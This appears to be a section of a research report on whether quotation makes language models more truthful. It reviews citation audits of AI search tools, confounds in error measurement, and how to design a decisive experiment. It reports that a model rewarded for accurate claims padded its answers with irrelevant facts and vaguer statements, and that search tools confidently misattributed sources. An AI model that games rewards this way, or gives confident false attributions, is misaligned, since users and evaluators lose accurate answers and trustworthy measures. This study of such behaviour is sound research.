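### Finding the source of a quotation

VerbatimRAG can trace its quotations to their source because it copies them from a retrieved page. In February 2025, journalism researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center tested the reverse task by giving AI search tools real quotations and asking for the source. These tools could search the web, unlike the models trained to name documents from memory.

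For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They then asked eight tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT Search misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. In 154 of Grok 3's 200 responses, the link led to an error page, sometimes even when Grok had identified the article correctly. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

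The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free ones but also made more errors, because they declined less often. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, which may explain why a tool could not find an article but not why it named a different one.

The researchers ran each query once, and few people use a chatbot this way. They chose the task because it is easy for a search engine, so the error rates should not be applied to ordinary questions. The results do show that these tools could not reliably identify a source even when they had its exact words and access to the web.

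A larger audit later in 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, looked at ordinary news questions. The European Broadcasting Union ran the study with the BBC, and journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked 2,709 responses from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

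Of these responses, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 31% had a significant problem with sources, such as crediting a false claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. According to the EBU and BBC report, 72% of Gemini's responses had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. These figures are not comparable with the Tow Center's because the tasks differ.

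ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of assistants' responses with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37% in the later one. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the audit, since the overall figure was 45%. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), though the assistants have changed a good deal since the journalists tested them.

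Better sourcing would show readers where a claim comes from, but they would still have to judge the source. In the same month, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a case in which chatbots cited an unreliable publisher.

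## What a study must control for to separate quotation from truth

Some studies have found fewer errors in answers that quote more, or in models trained to quote, but quotation may not be the reason. Errors can also fall because the subject is famous, the model declines difficult questions, or the source is reliable. Researchers have to control for these factors before concluding that quotation itself reduces errors.

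### Popularity as a common cause

Models tend to quote more and answer more accurately on subjects that appear often in their training data. Answers about these subjects would therefore contain more quotation and fewer errors even if quoting did not improve accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about popular subjects and gets 5% wrong, then answers 100 about obscure subjects and gets 30% wrong. Quotation makes up most of the text in 80 of the popular answers and 20 of the obscure ones. Within each group, quotation makes no difference to the error rate:

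| | Mostly quotation | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Popular subjects | 4 wrong of 80 (5%) | 1 wrong of 20 (5%) |
| Obscure subjects | 6 wrong of 20 (30%) | 24 wrong of 80 (30%) |
| All subjects | 10 wrong of 100 (10%) | 25 wrong of 100 (25%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that quotation cuts errors by more than half. Weller and colleagues' hand-checked sample has only the equivalent of that row, because they grouped answers by QUIP-Score and not by subject.

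Frequency in the training data can by itself change a model's answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 invented people, arranged in pairs. The researchers further trained a Ministral model and a Llama model on 40 sentences about each person, varying only how often those sentences linked the person to a particular keyword. They then gave the models the biographies of both people in a pair and asked which one fitted a description. Both models leaned towards the person whom training had linked to the keyword more often, but the effect was about ten times as large in the Ministral model.

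A study can remove much of the effect of popularity by comparing popular subjects only with popular ones and obscure subjects only with obscure ones, but the size of that effect differs between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database. From the least to the most popular subjects, GPT-5.4's precision, the share of its statements that were correct, rose only from 76% to 79%, while DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 51% to 63%. GPT-5.4's recall rose more than its precision, from 24% to 39%.

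Some kinds of error are more common on popular subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave false answers about 95% of the time on the least popular subjects and 48% on the most popular. Yet one type of false answer, in which the model represents the subject internally much as it does when it answers correctly, rose from 1% to 14%.

A more reliable approach is to ask a model trained to quote and a comparison model the same questions, then compare the two full sets of answers, which cover the same mix of subjects. If the researchers keep only the answers that contain quotations, those will again be mostly about popular subjects.

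### Counting the questions a model declines

Training a model to quote may also make it decline more questions, as Quote-Tuning seems to have done. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors per question asked | Errors per question attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 28 | 12 | 60 | 12% | 30% |

Model B gives fewer false answers in total, but a larger share of the answers it gives are false. A paper that reported only one of these error rates could make either model look better, depending on which rate it reported.

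Real models differ in the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined far more often. The published figures imply that 44% of Llama's attempted answers and 60% of Gemma's were hallucinations, a gap about half as large.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate differently, as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 81% on this measure, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 26%. The table converts these figures using the models' accuracy, which was 39% for GPT-5 and 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

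| | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of responses not fully correct | 81% | 26% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions asked | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of right and wrong answers | 56% | 58% |

The last row leaves out partly correct answers, which the paper counts separately. Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower because it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5.

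Effective reliability, one of the measures in the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), combines the counts into a single score by subtracting the share of questions a model answers incorrectly from the share it answers correctly. Model A would score 60% and Model B 16%. But a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in AA-Omniscience. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers is safer, because readers can calculate any of these rates from them.

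Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, show how to separate more accurate answers from more declined questions when testing a training method. They rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, when a second model found no contradiction between its response and relevant web pages. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, errors fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions asked. But the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions, and errors fell only from 77.7% to 59.8% of questions attempted.

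When made to answer every question, the model was 20.2% accurate before training and 20.6% accurate after, so the training had taught it when to decline without teaching it many new facts. The same check on a model trained to quote would show whether quoting helps it recall facts or only makes it more cautious.

### Which part of the answer is a quotation

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and the response makes ten claims. Nine are accurate sentences about the bridge's length, designer and materials, copied from an encyclopaedia. The tenth gives the wrong opening year in the model's own words. The answer is wrong even though 90% of the claims are quoted and true.

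If a response is heavily quoted but its false claim is not, researchers who record one QUIP-Score and one verdict for the whole response will count it as a heavily quoted wrong answer. Weller and colleagues' short-answer experiments have a related problem, because they measured quotation in the explanation but accuracy in the answer.

To separate quotation from truth, researchers can examine each claim individually and record whether it answers the question, whether it is a quotation and whether it is true. To avoid counting sentences assembled from fragments as quotations, they could require that a single document contain the subject and the answer together in the same words.

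Error rates per claim can also mislead, because a model can lower them by adding irrelevant facts. If the response about the bridge included ten more true sentences, its error rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and the year would still be wrong. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were correct, it added true but irrelevant information and made vaguer statements. A reward for quotation could easily have the same effect, since background information is often the easiest part to quote.

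Counting claims reveals such padding. With the researchers' own reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the lost claims were unsupported.

### Separating the source from the act of quoting

Quote-Tuning rewarded quotation only from Wikipedia. If a model becomes more truthful after such training, the cause could be the quoting or the quality of Wikipedia. A model that learned to agree with Wikipedia in its own words might improve just as much. The experiments with counterfactual documents also suggest that a model might get worse if it learned to quote an unreliable source. Researchers therefore need to vary the accuracy of the corpus and the amount of quotation independently.

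Changing the facts in Wikipedia articles is a better way to make the inaccurate corpus than collecting conspiracy websites, which differ from Wikipedia in much more than accuracy. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that truth in natural text is confounded with style, topic and frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) changed the facts in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in two ways. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type. The other used consistent substitutions, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

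The choice between random and consistent errors probably matters. In his main experiments, Krestnikov trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution his program could have generated:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

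A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of these models (86 million parameters) scored 59.0%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, so it had no preference for the truth. One other consistent false rule did produce a preference for the truth, with a score of 55.6%, and Krestnikov cannot explain the difference.

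If larger models behave similarly, a corpus with random errors would make quoting look safer than it is, because models partly resist such errors. Popular misconceptions are more like consistent errors, since many documents repeat the same mistake.

A study must also vary the amount of quotation while changing little else. Chen, Brahman and colleagues, whose ParaPO method reduces copying, came close to this. They trained Tulu 3 8B to prefer memorised passages when the prompt contained "Copying: Yes" and paraphrases when it contained "Copying: No". The model could recite 27.5% of a set of well-known books and poems in the first setting and 10.5% in the second. Its average score on tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same, at 72.7 and 72.5.

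But these tests mostly call for short answers, which leave little room for quotation to help. An automatic judge also rated the model's longer responses considerably lower when copying was off, so the switch affected more than copying.

Prompting experiments need a similar control, because changing the wording of a question can itself correct an answer. Kim and colleagues call an error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly under another wording, instruction or sampling setting that adds no information. They found that about ten paraphrases were enough to classify most errors reliably. Studies should therefore compare an instruction to quote with several neutral rewordings of the question, not just with the original.

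A study must also control for answer length. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues found that when models answered from a supplied passage, answers that occurred more often in the training data were much more likely to match the answer key. That could be partly because short phrases are both more common and easier to match exactly.

### How many answers a study needs

The number of answers required depends on the size of the effect. If the error rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

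n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Chandrahas (2026) uses the same kind of approximation in *evalci*, a software package for comparing models. For a fall from 20% to 15%, the approximation gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 answers per group.

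Smaller effects take far more answers to detect. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 19% takes about 25,000 answers per group. Weller and colleagues' hand-checked sample had 50 answers in each band. With groups of that size, the error rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Asking both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are difficult for every model. Suppose that only the model trained to quote is right on 8% of the questions, and only the comparison model is right on 3%, so the error rate again falls from 20% to 15%. McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where one model is right and the other is wrong, then needs about 340 questions in total instead of 900. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible.

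Claims from the same response are not independent, so 900 claims from 90 responses provide much less evidence than 900 separate answers. Miller illustrates this with DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating questions about the same passage as related tripled the margin of error, so the full set gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions.

When a study tests many prompts, the best of eight, for example, may also have scored highest by luck. Chandrahas re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

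Researchers need several training runs of each method, because testing a model on more questions does not reduce the differences between runs. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated the same stretch of training on identical data and got different results, which they attribute to how the work is divided among processors. For one model and question set, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across three identical runs, which could hide an effect of five points.

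### A decisive experiment

An experiment that dealt with all these problems could proceed as follows:

1. Start with an open model whose training data anyone can search, such as OLMo 2. The models in *Hubble* (2025), built for research on memorisation, are another option. They have 1 or 8 billion parameters and learned from at most 500 billion tokens, and their data and training code are public.
2. Choose real subjects ranging from obscure to famous, and prepare an accurate article and an altered one about each. Train one copy of the model further on the accurate articles and another on the altered ones.
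3. Make two versions of each copy. Train one to prefer answers that quote more from the articles it has seen. Train the other on pairs of the same length in which the preferred answer sounds more like an encyclopaedia but contains no more quotation.
4. Ask all four models the same questions, first allowing them to decline and then requiring an answer.
5. Rewrite each claim in plain language, so that its style does not reveal which model produced it. Have people who don't know the source check it against independent evidence.
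6. Report the right, wrong and declined answers separately for subjects that appear in few, some or many training documents.

Training two copies of a model, one on accurate articles and the other on altered versions, is better than rewarding one model for quoting either set. The two versions of an article differ in only a few words, so QUIP-Score would hardly distinguish them, just as the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower hardly lowered the score.

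If quoting helps because the source is accurate, rewarding quotation should reduce errors in the copy of the model trained on accurate articles and increase them in the copy trained on altered ones. If quoting itself prevents fabrication, both copies should give fewer answers that appear in neither version of the article. Both effects could occur together, so the copy trained on altered articles could invent less but say more false things because it would be repeating those articles.

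The experiment needs more answers than a simple comparison would. Suppose quoting lowers the error rate from 20% to 15% with accurate articles and leaves it at 20% with altered ones. Detecting that difference in effect takes about 1,900 answers from each of the four models, or 7,600 in total, if the answers are independent. Reliable results for each level of popularity would take more. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) is a possible source of subjects, with 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models divided into three levels of popularity by Wikipedia page views. For an open model, counting the relevant training documents would be more direct than using page views.

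A fifth model, trained to prefer answers with more correct claims, would show whether quotation works better than rewarding accuracy directly. Chen, Asai and colleagues included such a model as a baseline, trained much like Quote-Tuning. They generated eight responses per prompt and paired the two that differed most in accuracy, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. Training on these pairs lowered the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 66.9%.

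Nadkarni and colleagues have carried out the training-document part of this design. They found the point at which OLMo 2 first learned a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, replaced the documents from that stretch of training that mentioned both names, and trained the model again. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have achieved by always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Replacing every document that mentioned either name, up to 44% of the documents, prevented the model from learning the facts at all. But the models chose their answers from a list, so there was no quotation to measure.

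A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that rewarded quotation from both an accurate and an inaccurate training corpus. Training on the scale of Quote-Tuning is fairly cheap, so most of the cost of such a study would probably come from having people check the answers.
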